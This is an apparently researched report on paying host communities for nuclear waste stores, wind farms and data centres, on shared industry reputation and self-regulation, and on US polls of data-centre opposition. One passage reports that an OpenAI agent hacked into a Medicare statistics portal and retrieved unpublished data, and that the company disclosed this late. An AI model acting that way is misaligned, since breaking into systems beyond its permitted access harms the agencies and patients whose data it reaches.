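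Psychologists have argued about crowding out for decades. Two reviews of laboratory experiments, published in the 1990s, called it largely a myth. In 1999 Edward Deci and colleagues replied with an analysis of 68 experiments, which found that rewards did reduce people's motivation to do things they already found interesting. The earlier reviews had included dull tasks, for which people had no such motivation to lose. Likewise, paying a host community can only crowd out a sense of civic duty that residents already have. A national store for nuclear waste appeals to civic duty in a way that a private company's data centre may not, so crowding out could be weaker for data centres, though residents could still take the money as a sign of danger.

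Withdrawing a payment may not repair the damage either. When a daycare centre in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. The number of late parents stayed high after the centre dropped the fine.

### Nuclear waste in Finland, Sweden and the United States

Finland and Sweden let municipalities refuse a permanent nuclear waste store, while the United States chose a site over the objections of the state that would have to host it.

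When SKB, the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, went looking for suitable rock in the 1980s, it met angry residents. SKB had yet to learn that "you can't just turn up with a digger", according to Britain's official advisers on radioactive waste, who visited Sweden in September 2026 and whose account is reprinted in nuclear-news' *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste* (2026). After this early opposition, SKB asked municipalities across the country whether they would like to find out how a store might affect them. Eight expressed an interest, and SKB paid for detailed studies of their economies and social conditions.

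SKB respected the right to refuse. It left two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, after voters rejected further investigation in referendums in 1995 and 1997. By 2009 the choice was between Östhammar and Oskarshamn. Before SKB announced its decision, it and its owners agreed to support development projects worth up to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities, with three-quarters of the benefit going to the one that did not get the store. The money was hard to describe as a bribe because neither municipality could increase its share by winning.

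SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. The municipal council formally accepted the store in October 2020, and 82% of respondents to that year's local poll supported the plans, according to *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*, a British government news story.

Finnish law lets a host municipality veto a waste store. In January 2000, the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept one at Olkiluoto. Under a deal with the council, the waste company Posiva had agreed to lease and restore an old manor house and lend the municipality money for a new home for elderly people. Payment was part of the process, but the council could have refused both the money and the waste.

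The United States did roughly the reverse. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only site the Department of Energy could consider for a nuclear waste repository. It offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if Nevada gave up its right to object. Nevada refused, and when its governor vetoed the site in 2002, Congress overrode him. Officials in Nye County, where the mountain stands, were much friendlier to the project than the rest of the state, so whether a host community consents can depend heavily on who counts as part of it.

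The three projects had reached very different points by late 2026:

| | Finland | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Olkiluoto | Forsmark | Yucca Mountain |
| Could the host refuse? | Yes | Yes, with a narrow exception in law | The state objected, but Congress overrode it |
| Position in 2026 | Operating licence granted in October | Under construction since 2025 | Stalled |

Finland's government has granted the world's first licence to operate a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The operator, Posiva, can't put any waste underground until the safety regulator has carried out a final inspection, and it has given no start date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). In Sweden,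 SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository* says the store should be ready for waste in the 2030s.

American power companies still keep spent fuel at scattered sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) reports that the federal government has paid reactor owners $12.2 billion in court judgments and settlements for failing to take the fuel away. That sum would have covered 610 years of the $20 million annual payments that Nevada turned down, though a larger offer might not have won the state's consent. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the Trump administration now wants to abandon Yucca Mountain and work with willing states, and that Nevada's senators have introduced a bill to rule the site out permanently. The Department of Energy has signed preliminary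 agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for "campuses" that could handle nuclear fuel and waste.

The comparison supports a right to refuse but can't isolate its effect. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, and many residents worked in the industry or knew someone who did. Nevada had no commercial reactors and had already hosted the government's atomic bomb tests. The two Swedish municipalities that voted no had no reactors either.

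Giving communities the right to refuse a site does not ensure that any will accept one. In Pennsylvania, the developer of a radioactive waste site offered townships jobs, money and guaranteed house prices, but none volunteered. Oberholzer-Gee and Howard Kunreuther suggested in 1999 that social pressure was the reason, because residents who might have agreed would have had to say so in front of their neighbours.

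### Wind farm funds and local ownership

Wind farms are a closer parallel to data centres because developers build many of them, usually for profit, and can choose among sites. In Scotland, developers commonly pay into a fund for local projects. The Scottish Government recommends £5,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity, so the developer of a 50-megawatt wind farm would pay £250,000 a year.

Local ownership goes further than payment because it gives residents some control as well as a share of the profits. *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?* (Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen, 2010) compared the Scottish island of Gigha, whose residents owned three turbines, with nearby Kintyre, where companies owned the wind farms. The islanders were more positive about wind power, although most people in Kintyre also liked it. In Germany, *Local acceptance of renewable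 energy* (Fabian Musall and Onno Kuik, 2011) found that residents of Zschadraß, which part-owned its turbines, viewed them more favourably than residents of Nossen, where the turbines were commercially owned.

Neither study assigned ownership at random, and communities that buy turbines are unusual. Gigha's residents had bought their whole island in 2002, so they already had practice at managing property together. Owning the turbines may have made residents like them, or a close-knit community may have been more likely both to buy turbines and to like them.

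From 2009, Danish law required developers to offer at least 20% of the shares in a new wind project to people living nearby. But buying shares took savings, and neighbours who bought none still heard and saw the turbines. Marie Leer Jørgensen and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines* that this and other Danish compensation schemes did little to increase acceptance. In 2020, Denmark replaced the share offer with annual payments to the turbines' nearest neighbours.

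Evidence on when to make an offer is thinner and comes mostly from interviews, in which some residents call a fund a bribe if it is offered while councillors are still deciding. British law reflects the same worry. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld a decision to quash permission for a wind turbine in Gloucestershire because the council had taken into account the developer's promise to give 4% of its turnover to a local fund. A planning authority may consider how a turbine affects the land around it, but may not count an unrelated gift in the developer's favour. The rule protects the integrity of the decision but makes it harder for residents to weigh the harm and the payment together.

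### How a community benefit agreement works

A community benefit agreement puts payment and consent in one contract. The developer signs it with a local government or a coalition of community groups, and the groups usually promise in return to support the project or at least not to fight it. A 2001 agreement in Los Angeles became a model for many others in the United States. The developer of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena promised local hiring, affordable housing and money for parks, and a local coalition agreed not to oppose the project.

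A well-drafted agreement specifies who will measure compliance, how often, and what the developer owes if it breaks a promise. A noise limit at the nearest house, with a daily penalty for exceeding it, gives residents something to enforce, while a promise to "be a good neighbour" does not. In parts of the United States, developers can also make binding promises to the local government when they ask it to change how a site may be used. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, calls these promises "proffers".

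An agreement can't win a community's consent if the people who sign it don't represent the people affected. At Atlantic Yards, a large development in Brooklyn, eight groups signed an agreement in 2005, and several of them received money from the developer. The developer never hired the independent monitor that the contract required. Residents who opposed the project had little reason to feel consulted.

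### Testing offers for data centres

Pollsters have begun to ask Americans what would make a data centre acceptable, but no experiment with published effect sizes appears to have compared bill relief, tax revenue, noise limits, local ownership and a local vote. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) describes research on public opinion about data centres as limited. The closest match is an experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions and measured their opinions before and after to learn which kinds of investment they preferred. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes the design but does not report the effect of each offer.

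The institute has published figures on price. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), researchers surveyed more than 3,200 American adults and found that about two-thirds opposed a data centre in their area. They asked the 2,642 people who did not support one what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only more than $1 million. Wealthier people wanted more: the median was $50,000 among those with household incomes above $150,000. At $10,000 each, a county of 24,000 people would cost:

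24,000 × $10,000 = $240 million

That is a lot of money, but a hyperscale data centre can cost billions. The survey's more serious weakness is that it put the question only to people who did not already support a data centre, so it could not detect crowding out among those who did. Suppose that 20% support a project for nothing and that $10,000 wins over half of the other 80%:

20% + 40% = 60% in favour

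If the offer also drove away half of the original supporters, as it did in the first Swiss survey, the total would be:

10% + 40% = 50% in favour

The company would then have spent $240 million and still have no majority. People may also name a high price in a survey to show their anger, or a low one because the data centre is hypothetical.

Other polls have tested specific terms:

- The Rainey Center asked voters how various messages affected their support. For upgrades to the electricity grid, 42% said they became more supportive, 33 points more than said they became less so. The net gain was 28 points for community benefits such as local funds and jobs, and 22 for a pledge to ratepayers.
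- Global Strategy Group's *Climate Power GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), a poll for a group that campaigns for clean energy, found voters hesitant about local data centres in general but receptive to ones that ran on wind and solar power.
- The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters. With no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep a data centre out and 21% would allow it. With safety rules attached, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it.

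These results are useful hints, but people who say a message made them more supportive may only mean that they liked it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, does not say it assigned respondents at random, so some may have changed their answers because they saw the two offers side by side. Its result also concerns how AI systems behave, which paying a town cannot change. The National Security Institute likewise reports that people weigh the local pros and cons of a landfill, warehouse or nuclear plant, but judge the whole AI industry when asked about a data centre.

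A YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 suggests otherwise. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed it, concluded that people judged data centres much like other large industrial projects. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that the expected effect on local quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices. That may overstate its influence, because saying a data centre will make local life worse is close to saying you don't want it. Opinion also seems to have hardened between the two surveys, so both findings could have been right at the time.

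### When payment helps

The strongest case is for a real right to refuse. If a project will go ahead whatever residents say, paying them compensates them without obtaining their consent. Nevada would have had to drop its objection to receive any money. A company that grants this right has to be prepared for a refusal, as happened to SKB twice. It can limit its losses by asking early, while it still has other sites and has spent little on any of them.

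An early offer is also less likely to look like an attempt to buy off protesters. But offering early isn't enough, since the Swiss respondents turned against compensation before anyone had started building. SKB's approach was probably better because the municipalities had years to study the project, and the company negotiated the money separately from the choice of site.

Compensation should also match the harm. A discount on electricity does not help someone kept awake by cooling fans, who would gain more from a quieter design, an enforceable noise limit or the chance to sell her house at its old price. At Quellaveco in Peru, where farmers feared losing their water, Anglo American built a dam that supplied it. A guarantee of house prices also costs the company little if the project turns out to be as harmless as promised. It may therefore reassure people where cash would worry them, though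 Pennsylvania's townships were offered such a guarantee and still did not volunteer.

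## Can one careful company keep its standing in a distrusted industry?

A data centre developer can accept every refusal, compensate its neighbours fairly and still meet hostility because of something a competitor did. Zeneca labelled its GM tomato purée honestly but lost its shelf space along with everyone else. Management researchers explain such cases by shared reputation, which firms in an industry have because the public cannot easily tell them apart. In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons", comparing it to a fishery that any one boat can deplete at the others' expense.

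### How one company's accident costs the others

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite several earlier studies of how one company's mistake can hurt its rivals. After one company recalled a drug, the shares of 50 rival drug companies fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, an executive at another oil company, Amoco, complained that "we were doing fine until Exxon spilled all that oil".

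Another reason, besides ignorance, is that governments and insurers often treat a whole industry alike because a single rule is easier to apply. The US government charged every chemical producer a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which companies had filled them. A careful company can therefore pay for an accident even if nobody blames it.

### The temptation to leave it to others

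Suppose an industry has ten companies of equal size. Any of them can spend $30 million a year on safety, which prevents accidents that would have cost the industry $100 million in lost sales and new regulation. The public blames all ten companies equally for any accident, so each saves $10 million when one of them takes precautions. The table shows what one company gains, depending on what the other nine do.

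| | It spends $30 million | It spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None of the others spend | 10 − 30 = −$20 million | $0 |
| All of the others spend | 100 − 30 = $70 million | $90 million |

The company is $20 million better off if it spends nothing, whatever the others do. But if all ten spend nothing, each gains nothing instead of the $70 million it could have gained.

A penalty of more than $20 million for companies that don't spend would solve the problem. So would a better-informed public. Let *s* be the share of the damage that falls directly on the company at fault, with all ten splitting the rest equally. By taking precautions, a company then saves itself, in millions of dollars:

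100*s* + 100(1 − *s*) ÷ 10 = 10 + 90*s*

This exceeds the $30 million cost once *s*, the share of the damage that falls on the right company, is above about 22%. The public therefore doesn't have to identify the culprit perfectly.

A larger company also has more reason to pay for the precautions. If each company's losses were proportional to its size, one with 40% of the industry would save $40 million and would pay for them even if no other company did.

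The example assumes that every company's precautions are equally useful. In *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, Fauchart and Cowan (2014) argue that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that it depends on the worst performer. If so, nine careful companies may gain very little while the tenth stays careless, and they might do better to spend some of their money helping or disciplining it.

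### Inspections at nuclear plants

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities realised that an accident at any plant would affect all of them, so they chose to discipline the weakest among them. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," said the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created in December 1979. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits this kind of self-regulation with a surprising improvement in safety.

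The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill described INPO's methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) because it wanted oil companies to set up something similar. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

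Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. Executives sometimes lent staff to a struggling competitor because its failure would have hurt them too.

Besides facing embarrassment, utilities paid higher insurance premiums for plants with poor grades, and INPO reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors found repeated safety failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The regulator eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost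 their jobs.

American reactors later had far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably helped, although federal regulators also became stricter after 1979 and operators gained experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays for them.

INPO did little to help the public recognise a careful utility. It keeps its grades private, so people living near a reactor cannot look up how it scored. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, consider this a good balance because INPO publishes what it learns about operating procedures. Secrecy may well also make executives franker with one another. Twenty years after the accident, most Americans still opposed building more plants. INPO protected the industry's shared reputation mainly by making another disaster less likely.

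### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the industry's own polls showed people could not tell one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

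The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, such as telling neighbours about risks and reducing waste, but did not specify how much waste a company had to cut. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for breaking the codes.

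King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner, using federal emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The result fits the payoff example, since a company could benefit from the programme's good name without paying for real changes.

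The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their pollution more fully. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, but membership does not seem to have sped up the decline.

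The programme nevertheless appears to have protected the industry's shared reputation. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how other companies' shares moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion, between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began.

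Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the recovery and found no sign that they did. The improvement was also concentrated in accidents at the association's member companies. Before the programme, these accidents cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than accidents elsewhere, but the difference then disappeared.

Barnett and King think better communication was the reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, paid for advertising and helped one another respond to emergencies, which may have made an accident less surprising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears, although he still expected accidents. The researchers did not measure how much each company communicated, so their explanation is a plausible guess. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what a plant's neighbours will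 accept.

Members of the industry's self-regulation programme gained no special protection from other companies' accidents. Non-members benefited from the programme just as much, yet companies kept taking part. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) found evidence that they did so to maintain the programme because it helped the whole industry. Companies are therefore strongly tempted to free ride, but they sometimes cooperate anyway.

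Together, these findings are uncomfortable for people living near a plant, because an industry association can calm the reaction to accidents even if its members clean up no faster than their competitors. The association later became stricter and reportedly disciplined some members.

### Do people distinguish between AI companies?

*The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that three in four of the 1,566 American voters surveyed either chose no company or were unsure which one they could trust to run a data centre responsibly. Drapeau is a founding partner of Veleonis, one of the two firms behind the survey, and uses the result to argue that the industry should offer communities better terms.

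His article combines voters who are unsure with voters who choose none, but the two answers mean different things. Unsure voters may not know how the companies differ, so a careful one could still win them over, while those who choose none may know the companies well and distrust them all. The remaining quarter named a company, so some voters do see differences, but a developer arriving in a new town should not expect its name to help much.

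A breach by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tested how far blame spreads. Early on 19 June 2026, one of the company's agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending in Australia when it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved unpublished data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not notify the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

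OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, still complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). He blamed OpenAI by name, so in that sense he distinguished it from its competitors. But Information Age also reports that the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law would presumably apply to other developers too, much as the American waste fee applied to chemical companies that had dumped no waste.

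By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that keeps quiet, even if its systems are no more dangerous. If Barnett and King are right about communication, openness should still help the company in the long run, because people who already know about small failures learn less from the next one. That argument is strongest when disclosure is prompt, since the delay in the Medicare case itself became a scandal.

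Experts know more about the companies, and some have criticised a developer known for its caution. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a public statement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long presented safety as its purpose. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the main charge, that Anthropic warns against AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center counted more than 1,000 within a week.

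A petition doesn't show what share of experts agree with it, and this one contained no claim that Anthropic's competitors were safer. But it suggests that a company which stands out for its promises will be judged by them. In the payoff example, a company gains from being distinguishable only if observers also conclude that it is careful.

People who deal with a company directly may be easier to convince. In the chemical industry's polls, a plant's neighbours could tell companies apart when the wider public could not, and the mining research also found that some companies got on much better than others with the people around them. A careful data centre operator may therefore keep its standing in a town where it has run a quiet site for years. Residents of a town where it has never built can judge it only by its record elsewhere and what they have heard about the industry.

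### What an AI industry body could enforce

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and develop common practices for the most advanced AI models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. A voluntary body like this can set conditions for membership, warn members about newly discovered dangers and expel a company that breaks its rules. It has no legal power to fine a developer, search its offices or order it to withdraw a model, and its rules do not bind companies outside it.

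The Forum should find it easier to organise its members than the chemical industry did, because there are so few companies at the frontier. INPO had only 26 utilities to deal with. But government regulation limited competition between those utilities, while AI developers compete fiercely and have more to lose by showing one another their work. *Changing Business as Usual* identifies similar obstacles to an INPO for oil companies, which feared exposing trade secrets and being accused of breaking antitrust law by setting joint safety rules.

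The oil spill commission also warned against giving the job to a lobby group. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil companies while campaigning against stricter regulation, and an industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". An AI association that wrote safety standards while lobbying against stricter regulation would face the same conflict.

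Outsiders would also have to act on what such a body found. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King says self-regulation will succeed only if stakeholders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. Voters who cannot name a company they trust can do neither, but an insurer could charge careless developers more, and a regulator could restrict what they release. By early December 2026, Congress had not created a regulator for advanced AI. Expulsion from the Forum would embarrass a developer but would not by itself stop it from releasing its next model. The owner of Peach Bottom, by contrast, could not restart its reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed.

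## What do people object to in AI and its data centres?

Americans' opposition to local data centres rose sharply between spring and summer 2026, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% opposed new data centres in their own area, up from 49% in the spring, the largest shift on any AI question in its surveys. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 68%, statistically unchanged from the spring. The summer survey covered 1,320 adult citizens and ran from 16 June to 19 July.

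### Opinions of AI

In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say it was moving too fast.

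People's worries about AI vary by subject. In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and 6% expected it to improve privacy. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where more people expected AI to help (57%) than to do harm (16%).

More people are using AI despite these opinions. The share of adults who never used it in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

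### Opinions of data centres

National polls show that more Americans oppose a local data centre than support one, but the share opposed varies. Gallup (2026) found 71% opposed. The polling company Public First found 46%, according to *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centres built. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew survey that asked a milder question, about comfort.

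| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults, by telephone | Favour or oppose a data centre "in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 71% opposed, 27% in favour |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 citizens, mostly online | Support or oppose new data centres in your area, or neither | 61% opposed, 14% in support |
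| Pew (Kennedy) | 20 July–9 August | 10,548 adults | Comfortable or uncomfortable with a new one in your area | About 60% uncomfortable |
| Public First (ITIF) | 8–12 August | 2,007 adults, online | Support or oppose one in your community | 46% opposed, 26% in support |

Part of the disagreement comes from people with no firm view. Gallup offered no neutral answer, while a quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents chose "neither". Leaving out everyone who didn't take a side makes the two organisations' results from early 2026 nearly identical:

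Gallup, March: 71 ÷ (71 + 27) = 72% opposed

Annenberg, February–March: 49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 70% opposed

Annenberg, June–July: 61 ÷ (61 + 14) = 81% opposed

A few polls have found more support than opposition for data centres. In June, Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that 38% would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose it. The pollster, Milltown Partners, advises AI companies. Yet 49% of the same respondents wanted a temporary ban on building data centres, and 16% were against one.

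Gallup used the same wording to ask about a nuclear plant, which 53% opposed. Many people would apparently rather live near a nuclear plant than near a data centre. But the data centre question came in a survey about the environment, after interviewers asked people how much they worried about the environmental impact of AI data centres. That may have increased the opposition.

Growing awareness accounts for some of the change during 2026. In January, 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centres and 50% had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were much more critical, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). On home energy costs, for example, 67% of them thought the effect was mostly bad, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. By August, 35% had heard a lot and 12% had heard nothing, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Americans'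 views on data centers have turned more negative*, reports, which leaves about 53% who had heard a little. If the two groups had kept their January opinions, the share of all adults who thought data centres were bad for energy costs would have been:

0.35 × 67% + 0.53 × 42% = 46%

The same calculation works for Pew's other questions:

| Share who say data centres are mostly bad for | January | August, if only awareness had changed | August, actual |
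|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 47% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 46% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 36% | 49% |

Greater awareness of data centres could account for about two-thirds of the rise in negative views of their effect on energy costs, but only about a third of the rise in negative views of their effect on quality of life. People who already knew about data centres must also have come to think worse of living near them.

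Opposition on this scale may be mainly American. Public First asked people in 15 countries whether they supported building more data centres. Support was 26% in the United States, about a third in Britain, France and Germany, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria, according to TechInformed. Many people have no view, so low support doesn't necessarily mean that a majority is opposed. Indians and Nigerians may expect more from the investment, or may have heard less about disputes between data centres and their neighbours.

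### Three explanations for the opposition

Researchers who have read the same American polls disagree about why people object. Andy Masley thinks the reasons people give are their real ones. According to TechSpot, he concluded that they are responding more to "object-level local environmental and economic harms", such as higher bills and noise, than to AI or Big Tech.

Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, argues that the practical complaints have too little factual support to explain so much anger, and instead blames distrust of the companies and a lack of visible benefits. Towns used to put up with dirty factories because the factories employed their residents, but data centres employ few people, and the cures and discoveries that AI companies talk about have mostly not happened yet.

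The writer Jasmine Sun visited towns where people were fighting over data centres and, in *No data centers in my backyard*, began to wonder whether "the technical content of data center deals is mostly beside the point". By Garimella's account of her reporting, residents refused to believe what companies told them about cooling or tax revenue, rather than arguing with it. This suggests a revolt against the power of technology companies, which need land and permits that local people can withhold. Sharmin Hossain, who protested in Philadelphia in August, objected to that power directly, telling WHYY that "unaccountable tech companies" were expanding surveillance (*Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026). She also mentioned water and electricity bills, so one person can hold all of these objections at once.

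These explanations lead to different predictions. If people object mainly to local harms, they should accept a data centre that causes none, whatever its computers do. If they object to AI itself, they should prefer a data centre that handles online banking to an identical one that runs AI. If they resent the companies' power, they should be more willing to accept the same building when a public body owns it or residents can veto it.

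Support for a local data centre falls if it would raise people's energy bills. A Politico poll found that 37% would support a data centre in their area. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support by 14 points, and the next $45 reduced it by only 11. Some people may have objected to paying anything at all for a technology company's electricity. The supporters who remained after the first $5 may also have been unusually committed.

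The reasons people give depend on how pollsters ask. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that when opponents answered in their own words, 18% mentioned water and 18% energy use. Only 15% mentioned higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News. In another poll from March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). Respondents to that poll probably chose from a list, and people readily agree with a reason that is suggested to them. In both polls, however, people cited resources and money far more often than they complained about AI itself.

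**AI.** Public First asked whether America should build more data centres for particular purposes. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 18 points when the purpose was banking, streaming and photo storage, but opponents led by 2 points when it was training AI models. Both kinds of data centre need power and cooling, so Masley's explanation does not easily account for the 20-point difference, although some respondents may have known that AI uses more electricity. Opponents led by 20 points when people were asked about an unspecified data centre in their own community. Whether a data centre is close to home therefore seems to matter about as much as whether it is used for AI.

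Navigator Research likewise found that people with a favourable view of AI supported a local data centre by 52% to 21%. But general dislike of AI cannot by itself explain why opposition to data centres grew in the Annenberg surveys, because opinions of AI stayed the same. Perhaps people who already disliked AI learned during 2026 what the buildings were for.

**Power.** None of these polls asked whether people's views would change if the data centre had a different owner or residents could veto it, so the third explanation remains untested. Few voters can name a company they trust to run a data centre, which is consistent with this explanation, but distrust could just as well make people expect higher bills.

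People who live far from any data centre may still object for local reasons such as noise, because the polls ask them to imagine a new one in their area. Axios reports that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data centre, and Garimella argues that opposition is much the same whether people live near one or not. But few people of any opinion live beside one, since the United States has only about 3,000, mostly in clusters, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). A better test of whether objections are local would ask the same person about a data centre nearby and an identical one in another state.

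Democrats and Republicans both oppose local data centres, but party still makes a considerable difference. Garimella puts opposition at roughly 70% in both parties, but Gallup found 75% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, with 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed. An August poll by Heatmap, an energy news company, found a wider gap. Opponents led supporters by 75 points among Democrats and 43 among Republicans, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

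Masley's explanation best fits the reasons people give and the fact that opinions of AI did not change. It fits less well with the preference for banking over AI, or with people rejecting a project before hearing its terms. The mixture of motives also seems to have changed. In November 2025, respondents to Stephen Ansolabehere's survey gave data centres 0.51 on a scale where 1 meant strong support, not far below warehouses at 0.61, according to the Salata Institute. By August 2026, Public First found net support of 21 points for a local warehouse and net opposition of 20 points to a local data centre. Warehouses also bring lorries, noise and floodlights, so local nuisance alone is unlikely to have caused that gap.

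### Are the complaints accurate?

**Electricity bills.** A data centre can lower or raise its neighbours' bills. Suppose that a utility has costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents for each. A new data centre buys another half a billion:

if serving it costs $20 million: $120 million ÷ 1.5 billion = 8 cents

if serving it costs $100 million: $200 million ÷ 1.5 billion = 13.3 cents

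In the first case, the data centre helps pay for power lines that everyone uses. In the second, everyone else helps pay for the data centre unless the regulator charges it a higher rate.

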